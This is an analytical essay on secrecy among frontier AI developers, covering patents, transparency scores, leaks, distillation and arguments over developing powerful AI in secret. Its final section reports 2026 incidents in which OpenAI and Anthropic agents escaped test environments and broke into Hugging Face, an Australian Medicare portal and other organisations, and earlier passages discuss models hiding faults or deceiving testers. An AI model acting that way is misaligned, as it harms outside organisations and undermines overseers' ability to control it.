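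The same reasoning probably applies to AI. If developers had patented every training method they invented, the public would know many more of those methods. It would still rely on the companies to volunteer evidence about dangerous capabilities, unless a law required them to provide it. Patents never provided oversight, so their absence alone can't explain the lack of it. The comparison with drugs is imperfect because regulators know how to judge a drug trial, while tests for dangerous AI capabilities are much less settled. This difference makes AI harder to regulate, but it doesn't mean patents would reveal more about those capabilities.

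### Control through licence terms

Patents could also benefit the public because an owner can license an invention on conditions. In principle, a developer could publish a method in a patent and still have a say in how others use it.

A common condition is a field-of-use limit, which allows some purposes and excludes others. The Supreme Court upheld one in *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938), in which a company licensed to make amplifiers for home use had sold them for use in cinemas. To enforce such a limit, the patent owner must discover the forbidden use and sue. The limit is also weaker once products are sold, because under *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), a patent owner who sells an item can't use the patent to control what the buyer does with it.

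The Broad Institute, a non-profit research centre in Massachusetts, holds important patents on CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. In 2016 it licensed the tool to Monsanto for use in crops, but the licence's ethical terms ruled out gene drives (which spread a gene through a wild population), sterile seeds and work on tobacco for smoking. If Monsanto had broken these terms, the institute could have ended the licence and sued. It would probably have found out about sterile seeds, at least, because farmers would have noticed that the seed they had saved did not grow.

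Even here the control is limited. The Broad Institute's earliest CRISPR patents should expire in the early 2030s, when people may still worry about gene drives. Other institutions also claim parts of the technology, and the Broad Institute can impose terms only to the extent that its own patents are valid.

OpenAI attaches conditions to its patents too. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), it pledges to use them only defensively, provided that the other party does not bring or threaten claims against it, help others to do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users." The last condition governs conduct, but it protects OpenAI and its users, so a company that endangered other people might not breach it. It is also unclear what counts as harm. The journal article *OpenAI's patent pledge* notes that the conditions raise new questions of interpretation. Courts have little experience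 with such pledges, which the UK High Court analysed for the first time in a dispute between Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech.

### A patent pool with standards

The most ambitious proposal is the patent pool in Calvin and Leung's third scenario. In a pool, companies license their patents to one another and sometimes to outsiders. Eight large holders of DVD patents, including Samsung and Toshiba, formed one so that manufacturers could get all their licences in one place. Calvin and Leung suggest that AI developers could agree on shared standards, "perhaps based on certain ethical principles", and license the pool's patents only to companies that accept them. Membership could depend on the same standards. One company could already refuse to license its patents to makers of autonomous weapons, and the members of a pool could refuse together. A pool could also require its members to test models for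 dangerous capabilities before releasing them.

If a member skips the tests, the other members' patents don't help them find out. If they do find out, they can expel the member and sue it for infringement, but they would face the same problems of proof and validity as any other owner of a training patent. The threat of a countersuit would also discourage the pool from enforcing its standards.

The pool could enforce the standards better by writing inspections and penalties into its membership agreement. But most of the enforcement would then come from the contract, which developers could sign without pooling any patents.

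Infringement would be easiest to prove against developers who publish their model weights, because anyone can examine the architecture of those models. The pool would therefore have the most power over the most open companies, giving them a reason to become more secretive.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. A single company can usually refuse to license its patents, but Calvin and Leung warn that companies that refuse together may break the law. They think a pool would be easier to organise if a few companies dominated the industry. But a joint refusal by those companies would look more like an attempt to shut out competitors.

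The 20-year limit on patents matters less for AI than for gene editing, because training methods become outdated quickly. Google's Transformer patent should last until about 2038 if the company keeps paying the fees. But a patent pool would need a steady supply of newer patents, and its members may prefer to keep their newest methods secret.

Patent holders may also prefer revenue, or popularity with customers, to enforcing standards. MPEG LA, a profitable business that licenses pooled software patents, loses money whenever it turns a customer away. Facebook once tried to add a term to the licence for React, its free programming tool, that would have revoked the licence of anyone who sued Facebook over patents. It dropped the term after developers objected. Google has owned the Transformer patent since 2020 and, as far as is publicly known, has not used it to make rivals accept safety conditions.

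Licence terms also can't stop the US government from using an invention. Calvin and Leung cite a 2015 court decision that the government may use patented inventions without the owner's permission, and that the owner can only claim compensation. A pool that refused to license its methods for autonomous weapons could not use its patents to stop the US military from using those methods.

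## What developers keep secret, and how secrets get out

Frontier developers used to publish much of what they now hide. OpenAI changed most visibly, because it started with a promise to share. When it announced itself as a non-profit in December 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world.

### From publication to secrecy

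A few weeks later, in January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk and other founders by email that the sharing did not have to last (reproduced in Willison, 2024). Sutskever was worried about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that as AI came closer, it would be "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Calvin and Leung later gave the same reason for expecting companies to keep publishing.

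OpenAI gradually disclosed less about its models. Its 2018 charter said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 still gave the model's size and the mixture of training data. The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 omitted both, along with the architecture, hardware, amount of computing and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition was the more important reason at the time.

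Other developers became more secretive too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, say that developers used to reveal more about their data, but became more secretive to gain a competitive advantage and protect themselves from liability. The researchers found no published data summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although EU law requires them. Some small open-source projects had published good summaries, so the work involved is probably not the main obstacle.

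By 2026, companies most often released notable models through an API, a service that lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers. They rarely shared training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's yearly AI Index. Some developers let anyone download their model weights, but none of the 16 notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full recipe for the training data.

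### What the Transparency Index measures

The most detailed measure of this secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks; and 36 cover its use after release.

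The team asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. It compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a high one.

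The table shows the percentage of indicators that selected companies met in eight areas.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI | IBM | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and content of training data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 15 |
| Usage data | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 25 |
| Computing power | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 100 | 26 |
| How the company acquired its data | 25 | 33 | 8 | 0 | 100 | 31 |
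| Risks | 60 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 32 |
| Safeguards in the model | 80 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 37 |
| Basic facts about the model | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 38 |
| Release process | 75 | 88 | 63 | 50 | 100 | 69 |

Anthropic and OpenAI reveal almost nothing about how they make their models but a good deal about risks and safeguards, so their secrecy is more selective than their overall scores suggest. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers. Only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release, whereas 12 published results of capability tests. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results attract customers, while reports of risk may attract lawsuits.

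IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly all of this and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses and its models are not at the frontier. The website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what goes into their models. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

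The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the fall since then is hard to interpret. The 2025 edition has 55 new indicators and kept only nine unchanged. It is also stricter, and it added several companies with low scores. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31. That drop is probably too large for the new criteria to explain, but Google's loss of six points and Anthropic's loss of five could easily come from the harder questions. Some companies also stopped answering questions they had answered before, which is better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs, which otherwise improved a great deal over the three years, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

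The index also gives every indicator equal weight, so a company gets as much credit for revealing its water use as for testing risks before release. It covers only public disclosure, so a developer that told a regulator everything in confidence would score no higher.

### How developers keep secrets

Employees sign confidentiality agreements, which matter a great deal in California because the law there generally lets people leave one developer and start work at a competitor the next day. Developers have also dismissed staff they accused of leaking.

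Developers can also limit what each employee knows. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff working on o1, its first reasoning model, had to check that colleagues belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. Such rules limit the damage one person can do, but they also reduce the number of employees who might notice a safety problem.

Model weights and algorithmic secrets need different protection, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists them as separate research problems. The weights are an enormous file, so a developer can keep them on a few machines and limit how fast data leaves the network. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At one megabyte a second, copying it would take about 23 days, and the security team would have that long to notice. Anthropic announced limits of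 this kind in May 2025. But an algorithmic secret may be a single idea that an engineer can remember, and limiting network traffic doesn't stop her from leaving with it.

Developers also hide part of what their models write. A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of this text, and gave competitive advantage as one reason. The full text would be excellent training material for a rival because it includes the steps as well as the answer. It might also contain signs that a model is planning something its answer conceals. OpenAI could still monitor the text, but outside researchers could not.

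Developers use contracts to protect some of what customers can see. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's terms are similar, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. To enforce such a term, the developer has to identify the customer and sue in a jurisdiction where a judgment would have practical effect.

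Eight of the 13 companies in the index describe how they protect their weights from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, although both cite security as a reason for not answering other questions. Wan and colleagues think that disclosure at this level does little or no harm to security, which seems right for a general description of the measures.

### How secrets get out

Leaks through departing employees are probably the hardest to stop, because a company can't make people forget what they know. In September 2025 xAI, Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information to their new jobs there. It also sued an engineer who had intended to join OpenAI (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026. xAI had pointed to eight employees who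 left for OpenAI at about the same time, but she wrote that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" (Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026)).

xAI tried again with a narrower claim. It said that one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, had revealed training techniques for its Grok 4 model in a recruiting presentation at OpenAI. Lin dismissed this version in June and did not allow another. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains that xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew or should have known it was hearing trade secrets. Lin also held that a company does not "acquire" a secret merely by listening to someone who volunteers it. In July xAI gave notice that it would appeal, and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs, according to Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*.

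The case ended before trial without settling whether any of xAI's methods reached OpenAI. If the ruling survives the appeal, companies will find it difficult to sue a competitor over what it heard in a job interview unless they have evidence that it asked for the secret or used it. Evidence of use would be inside the competitor's data centre, where a patent owner would also have trouble finding it. Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July over plans for devices, alleges more active conduct. Apple claims a former engineer kept a company laptop and downloaded dozens of confidential files after he left.

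Outright theft is easier to prosecute. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying files about the company's AI chips and data centres in May 2022 and continued for about a year. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile, he was working with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. Google has excellent security engineers, but it discovered the copying only around the end of 2023. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, though the conviction can't make the information secret again.

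Distillation requires no inside access to a company. A rival sends the company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to do this. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary heavy users. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models.

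These figures come from the accusers, and no court has tested them. Distillation is not limited to China. Musk admitted in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Beck Reed Riden note that checking a model against a rival's answers looks much like training on them, since both involve sending many questions and storing the replies. A developer that sues would have to prove what the other company did with the answers.

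It is also unclear whether distillation breaks trade-secret law. A distiller can argue that it studied a product on open sale, which is lawful reverse engineering. The developer can reply that the distiller broke its terms of use, and can cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). In that case, a competitor's bot collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The appeals court held that this might be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. But those quotes came from a database that someone had compiled and tried to protect, whereas a model generates new answers. No published decision has yet applied the case to distillation.

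Some leaks are accidents. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update to Claude Code, its programming tool, that included a file anyone could use to reconstruct the tool's source code. The company blamed human error and sent removal notices, but copies had already spread. The code did not include the model's weights. Meta's weights did leak in 2023, when it gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers and someone posted the files online within about a week. That leak was probably deliberate, and it shows that a company that shares weights with many outsiders can't count on getting them back.

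A rival may also legally discover the same method independently. OpenAI trained o1 by rewarding it for reasoning that led to correct answers, but published few details. In January 2025, four months after o1's release, DeepSeek released a comparable model called R1 and explained its own training method in a paper. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also alleges that DeepSeek built R1 partly by distillation, which could be true even if DeepSeek found those ideas independently. DeepSeek's paper made the ideas public, including to companies that had neither found nor copied them.

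### How long a secret lasts

Nobody has measured how long training methods stay secret, but researchers have measured how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the average delay at about three months in October 2025, and Mozilla now cites an Epoch figure of four months. Mozilla's own estimate is 4.4 months, based on data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. For closed models, this length doubles about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month delay means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

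The delay may be shrinking. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that an open model from Moonshot beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, though that is only one test in one field.

These figures measure how long a rival takes to match the leader's capabilities, which it may do well before it knows how the leader achieved them. The rival may have used another method, or distilled the leader's model without learning how it was made. The figures also count from the model's release, although the leader had the method earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so the figures leave out seven months in which OpenAI already had the method.

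The delay can also overstate how long a secret lasted. An open developer may know a method for months before it has enough chips to use it, and closed competitors, which hire from one another, may learn the method long before any open model uses it.

Individual cases suggest that secrets last longer than four months. News of the research that led to o1 reached the press in November 2023, 14 months before DeepSeek's paper. Meta released an open model roughly comparable to GPT-4 in July 2024, 23 months after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4. Both cases are famous and several years old, and competitors may move faster now. As a rough estimate, six months to two years seems plausible for an important training method.

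The model of secrecy and patents described earlier shows why it matters how long a secret lasts. In that model, the average is 1/*k* years. In the table below, only the life of the secret changes, and the other assumptions for an AI training method stay the same.

| Average life of the secret | Value if kept secret | Value if patented |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 26 | 29 |
| 14 months | 60 | 59 |
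| 24 months | 77 | 69 |

If methods became known after four months, patenting would be slightly better financially than secrecy. At 14 months the two are almost equal, so the financial case for secrecy is weaker than developers' behaviour suggests. Developers may expect their secrets to last longer than outsiders do. They may also care about things the model leaves out, such as lawsuits over training data, which a detailed patent application could make worse.

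### What rivals learn and the public doesn't

Rivals can learn a developer's methods by hiring its staff, questioning its models millions of times and running their own experiments. The public can do almost none of this, and a rival that works out a method has little reason to publish it. A secret can therefore lose most of its commercial value while the public still knows nothing about it. Competitors' models overtook GPT-4 long ago, but as far as is publicly known, OpenAI has not released the details it left out of its 2023 report on the model.

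Findings about safety get out less easily than training methods. A competitor can rediscover a training method by running the same experiments, which give similar results in any data centre, but it can't learn this way what happened when another company tested its unreleased model, or how often that model misbehaved when the company used it internally. Staff who change jobs may know these findings, but their confidentiality agreements cover them too, and the new employer hires them mainly for their knowledge of how to build models.

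A rival can also rediscover a secret method without learning about its dangers. Suppose a developer finds a cheaper way to train models, then finds that models trained this way are more likely to deceive the people testing them. It keeps both findings secret. A year later a rival works out the training method and starts using it. Unless the rival runs the right tests, neither it nor its customers will know about the deception problem.

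## The dispute over developing powerful AI in secret

People who think powerful AI could be dangerous disagree about whether its developers should work in secret. Some fear that published methods would reach careless or malicious people. Others fear that secrecy would let a few people make decisions for everyone, with no outsiders able to catch their mistakes.

### The case for secrecy

Some knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, imagines a microbe that is cheap to engineer and can wreck the natural environment, while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. The more independent groups can make it, the more likely one is to release it by accident, as blackmail or in a war. Advanced AI might produce technologies like this, and groups could agree on restraint more easily if fewer of them had such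 AI. Secret methods eventually spread, but even a year's delay gives other people time to prepare defences.

Secrecy can also protect a developer's lead, which the developer can use to make its AI safer. Bostrom gives the example of safeguards that take six months to add after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a long lead could add them and still be first, but one that is barely ahead would lose its place, perhaps to someone less careful. A lead also matters when safeguards make an AI less useful. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer well ahead of its rivals could use it and stay ahead. Bostrom argues that leads would shrink if everyone had the same algorithms, because only differences in computing power and data would remain.

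Six-month leads may not exist today. By the estimates given earlier, open models trail closed ones by three to four and a half months, and the nearest closed rival is presumably closer. So current secrecy probably doesn't give the leading developer enough time for a pause like the one Bostrom describes, though leads would be even shorter if developers published everything.

A third argument is that companies invest less in research if they can't profit from it. Bostrom takes this seriously but lists reasons why they would still invest. Copying an idea takes time, so its originator has a head start even without secrecy. A company may also sell something that the idea makes more valuable, and good researchers prefer employers who let them publish. He concludes that progress would probably speed up if one company published more of its basic research, but that the effect of requiring all companies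 to do so is unclear. The investment argument also fits badly with the argument about leads, because someone who wants more time for safety work may not mind if companies invest less.

Governments may also want to deny AI methods to hostile states. Linwei Ding's conviction for economic espionage at Google shows that the threat is real, and if a company publishes its methods, hostile states can get them without spying.

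### Bostrom's conclusions on each kind of openness

Bostrom asks how each kind of openness would affect two problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control a very powerful AI to use it for the common good. He doesn't conclude that developers should hide everything.

| Kind of openness | Bostrom's conclusion | Main reasons |
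|---|---|---|
| Source code and science | Good in the near term, possibly harmful later | Spreads useful technology, but makes the final race closer |
| Data | No separate conclusion | |
| Safety techniques | "Unambiguously good", if they don't reveal too much else | Outsiders can contribute, and every developer can use the results |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare and governments can step in, but rivals may speed up |
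| Goals, values and governance | Generally welcome | Helps projects whose aims many people share, and builds trust between rivals |

His reasoning suggests that publishing data would also make the race closer, if data and computing power are what still separate rivals once algorithms are public. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, is less worried about sharing data. She thinks papers and data are safer to share than code because it is hard to reconstruct working code from them. She also suggests publishing the part of the code that defines an AI's objective but not the part that pursues it, so that the public could see what the AI is for without learning how to build it. That would be difficult with today's models, whose aims come largely from training examples rather than a formula anyone could read.

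Bostrom's conclusion on science and code depends on whose welfare counts. Almost 1% of the population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive now has a reason to want very capable AI soon if it could save many of those lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and should therefore see a closer race as a serious drawback.

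Openness would also make it less likely that a small group keeps the benefits of AI for itself, and Bostrom finds this attractive. But he thinks problems that need global coordination would be harder to solve in a world with many competing AI powers, and on balance he expects the political effects of a closer race to increase existential risk.

The downside of openness also depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If that is far off, whatever a developer publishes now would have spread by then anyway, so a project could start open and become secretive later, roughly as OpenAI did. But as Bostrom points out, a developer that remains free to stop sharing hasn't made a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

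### The case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness was bad for humanity because it would cause a race that someone would win by cutting corners. He explains why he changed his mind in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that someone will train one by the end of the decade, though most of his argument would also apply if it happened later.

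His next premise is that a company will keep its AGI secret for at least some months. He guesses that companies already wait three to nine months to announce a new capability, and the seven months between GPT-4's training and release fit that guess. He expects the delay to grow once companies can use AI to automate their research, because their leaders will fear a public backlash and faster competitors, and may also fear being shut down.

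Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the company's leaders to tell the White House even if they have bad intentions. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

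A small group of developers is especially worrying because some faults are hard to see. Unlike an AI with an ordinary fault, one with the wrong goals may try to stop its developers from noticing. If it is more capable than they are and has wide access to their systems, one such failure could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo expects a few of these failures in any hurried project. He concludes that those in charge will most likely believe their AI is safe when it is misaligned, meaning that its goals or behaviour differ in some important way from what people should want. This is the most speculative part of his argument, and outside reviewers might also miss a well-hidden fault.

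Bostrom gives some support to the claim that outsiders would help. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about whether an AI is capable, but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety.

A calculation shows why both men worry about numbers. If each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one spots it is 26% with 30 reviewers (1 − 0.99³⁰) and 95% with 300. The same formula applies to Bostrom's worry about competitors. If each capable developer has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three developers and 88% with 20. These numbers are only illustrations, and real reviewers often share blind spots. Still, the effect of a disclosure depends heavily on whether it adds reviewers or capable developers.

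Kokotajlo's other objection applies even if the AI works as intended. The people who control it would have unprecedented power, possibly without the public knowing. They could use it to take over the government, or give in to lesser temptations, such as asking the AI how to avoid a trial for their earlier reckless decisions. Kokotajlo once thought the answer was for good people to build AGI first, but he now thinks good people would be tempted too.

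### Who would find out anyway

Kokotajlo also stopped believing that secrecy slows the race. He thinks rivals will go about as fast as they can whatever a company announces, and that the Chinese government will find out about an American AGI even if the American public doesn't. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The comparison could also be a reason for better security, because spies gave the Soviet Union information it wanted.

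In the forum discussion of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a reader replied that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Disclosure might therefore tell domestic rivals and developers of open models things they didn't know. Internal test scores would show them which research directions work and help them attract investment. If a company gave outside researchers access to its best models, someone could also distil them.

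Another participant answered that the effect on the whole industry matters more than the disadvantage to one company. Disclosure would do harm if companies spend more on safety when they have a bigger lead over domestic rivals, but that harm has to be weighed against the benefit of involving people outside the industry. The reader who had raised the objection added that if the companies that guard their secrets best also spend the most on safety, making everyone publish would mostly help careless companies catch up.

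Others in the discussion doubted that publicity would change much. One argued that no existing institution could turn the public's wishes into goals for an AGI, and that the government would probably take control of the project. Another thought progress was predictable enough for outsiders to guess what a leading developer had achieved in secret. But outsiders who guess that a company has a more capable model still don't know whether that model is safe.

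The main question is whether a developer would use its lead to work on safety. Bostrom shows only that a lead makes this possible. When development is secret, outsiders can't see whether the developer used its extra months to test safeguards or to train the next model.

### The analogy with computer security

Computer security specialists have argued about secrecy for much longer than AI developers have. They criticize relying on a hidden design to keep attackers out as "security by obscurity". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the opposing view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy steals the system. Its users need to hide only the key, which they can change if it leaks.

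Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder. But a flaw in the design exists whether or not anyone has published it, and secrecy keeps away people who might have reported it. Companies used to respond to such reports with legal threats, and some still do, but many now pay for them. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Companies had long warned that openness would harm innovation, but Hall and colleagues see no sign that it has crippled the industry. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who cautions that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix flaws promptly.

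The analogy works fairly well for a model that runs only on the developer's computers. If someone reports a dangerous fault, the developer can retrain the model, block certain requests or switch it off. These repairs may be imperfect, but they reach every customer.

Software users usually want a patch because the flaw puts them at risk, but someone who wants to misuse a model with published weights has no reason to replace it with a safer version, and the developer can't recall the old copy. Krakovna similarly argued that anyone with enough computing power could run AGI code, and that it would be hard to shut down. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't help either, because stolen weights are harder to replace than a stolen key. Replacing them takes another training run, and the thief can still use the old ones.

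Computer security has also had irreversible disclosures. AOL and Netflix released supposedly anonymous data about their users, and others later identified people in it. Hall and colleagues think the resulting research improved practice, but nobody could take the data back.

Openness can also make safety tests less reliable. If a developer publishes the questions, later models may learn the answers in training and pass without being any safer. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security for a disclosure that makes the system less useful. They also mention a suggestion that biosecurity is a better comparison for AI, because weaknesses in both fields are hard to fix. Overall, the security analogy is a good argument for publishing findings about models, but a poor one for publishing weights.

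### Models that never leave the company

Outsiders learn most about a model when its developer releases it. The developer may then publish test results, and customers and researchers can try the model themselves. A rule that requires tests before release doesn't apply to a model the developer never releases, unless the rule also covers internal deployment, the developer's use of the model in its own work.

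Secrecy makes the dispute harder to settle, because a careful developer and a reckless one may look the same from outside. If a model seems too dangerous to sell, keeping it inside the company stops customers from misusing it and rivals from distilling it. The cautious developer in Bostrom's example would do this during its pause. But outsiders would also see no release from a developer that was using the same model, with few safeguards, to design an even more powerful successor.

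Kokotajlo thinks automation will make internal deployment easier to hide, because AI research will need fewer people than earlier secret projects did. But developers need a lot of money, and investors like to see products, which discourages secrecy. Large data centres are also hard to conceal, although satellite pictures don't show what is running inside them.

His proposals therefore apply to models in internal use. Once a company's models reached an agreed score, it would publish its best internal results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using. It would also publish a safety case, an argument that its work doesn't endanger the public, and let employees criticise it openly. He estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would then go into checking the company's claims, though the same small group would still make the decisions.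 Other companies could learn from the published results but wouldn't receive the weights.

### The incidents of 2026

Internal use can also harm outsiders directly. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, broke into several organisations' systems while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing the agents.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* dates OpenAI's disclosure to late July.

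A month before that attack, an OpenAI agent got past the blocks on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines, and OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion.

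Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, in incidents dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident in September, in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Those affected knew | Public knew |
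|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role in late July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September (email sent) | 23 September |
| Three cyber-evaluation incidents (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | Uncertain | 30 July |
| Fourth cyber-evaluation incident (Anthropic) | Uncertain | By early September | Uncertain | Early September |

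The Anthropic dates are only outer limits. They don't show whether the company waited three months or three days after discovering what had happened.

The Medicare dates show that OpenAI was unaware of the intrusion for 54 of the 84 days before the email and knew about it for the other 30. A duty to report would have shortened only those 30 days. To discover the intrusion sooner, OpenAI needed to watch its agents more closely.

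None of the arguments for secrecy justifies the 30-day delay. OpenAI could have told Services Australia what its agent had done without revealing any weights or training methods. It gave a different reason for the delay, that it had been "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", and supported mandatory reporting of breaches (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

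OpenAI sent its email to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. But coordinated disclosure justifies delaying publication, not delaying notice to the system's owner. Telling the owner is also more urgent when someone has already used the flaw, as OpenAI's agent had.

Australian officials were slow as well. According to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Services Australia noticed the email about a day and a half after it arrived. It took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on the 19th. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". The public heard on 23 September, eight days after the portal went offline. The ongoing investigation may justify some of the wait, but a government that knows about an incident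 can also keep the public uninformed.

OpenAI's reporting policy can have a similar effect. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases, which did not appear to include the Australian one. Tom's Hardware explains that incidents affecting third parties go on a slower track for security reasons. The delay protects organisations that are still making repairs, but the public may hear last about the incidents that harmed someone outside the company.

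The incidents give some support to Kokotajlo's view that outsiders catch what developers miss. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI then reviewed its earlier tests and found the Australian intrusion. But the incidents hardly test his claim that rivals find out anyway, since the break-ins were limited and didn't involve a secret AGI. They also don't undermine the case for protecting training methods, because nobody needed to know those methods to respond to the break-ins.

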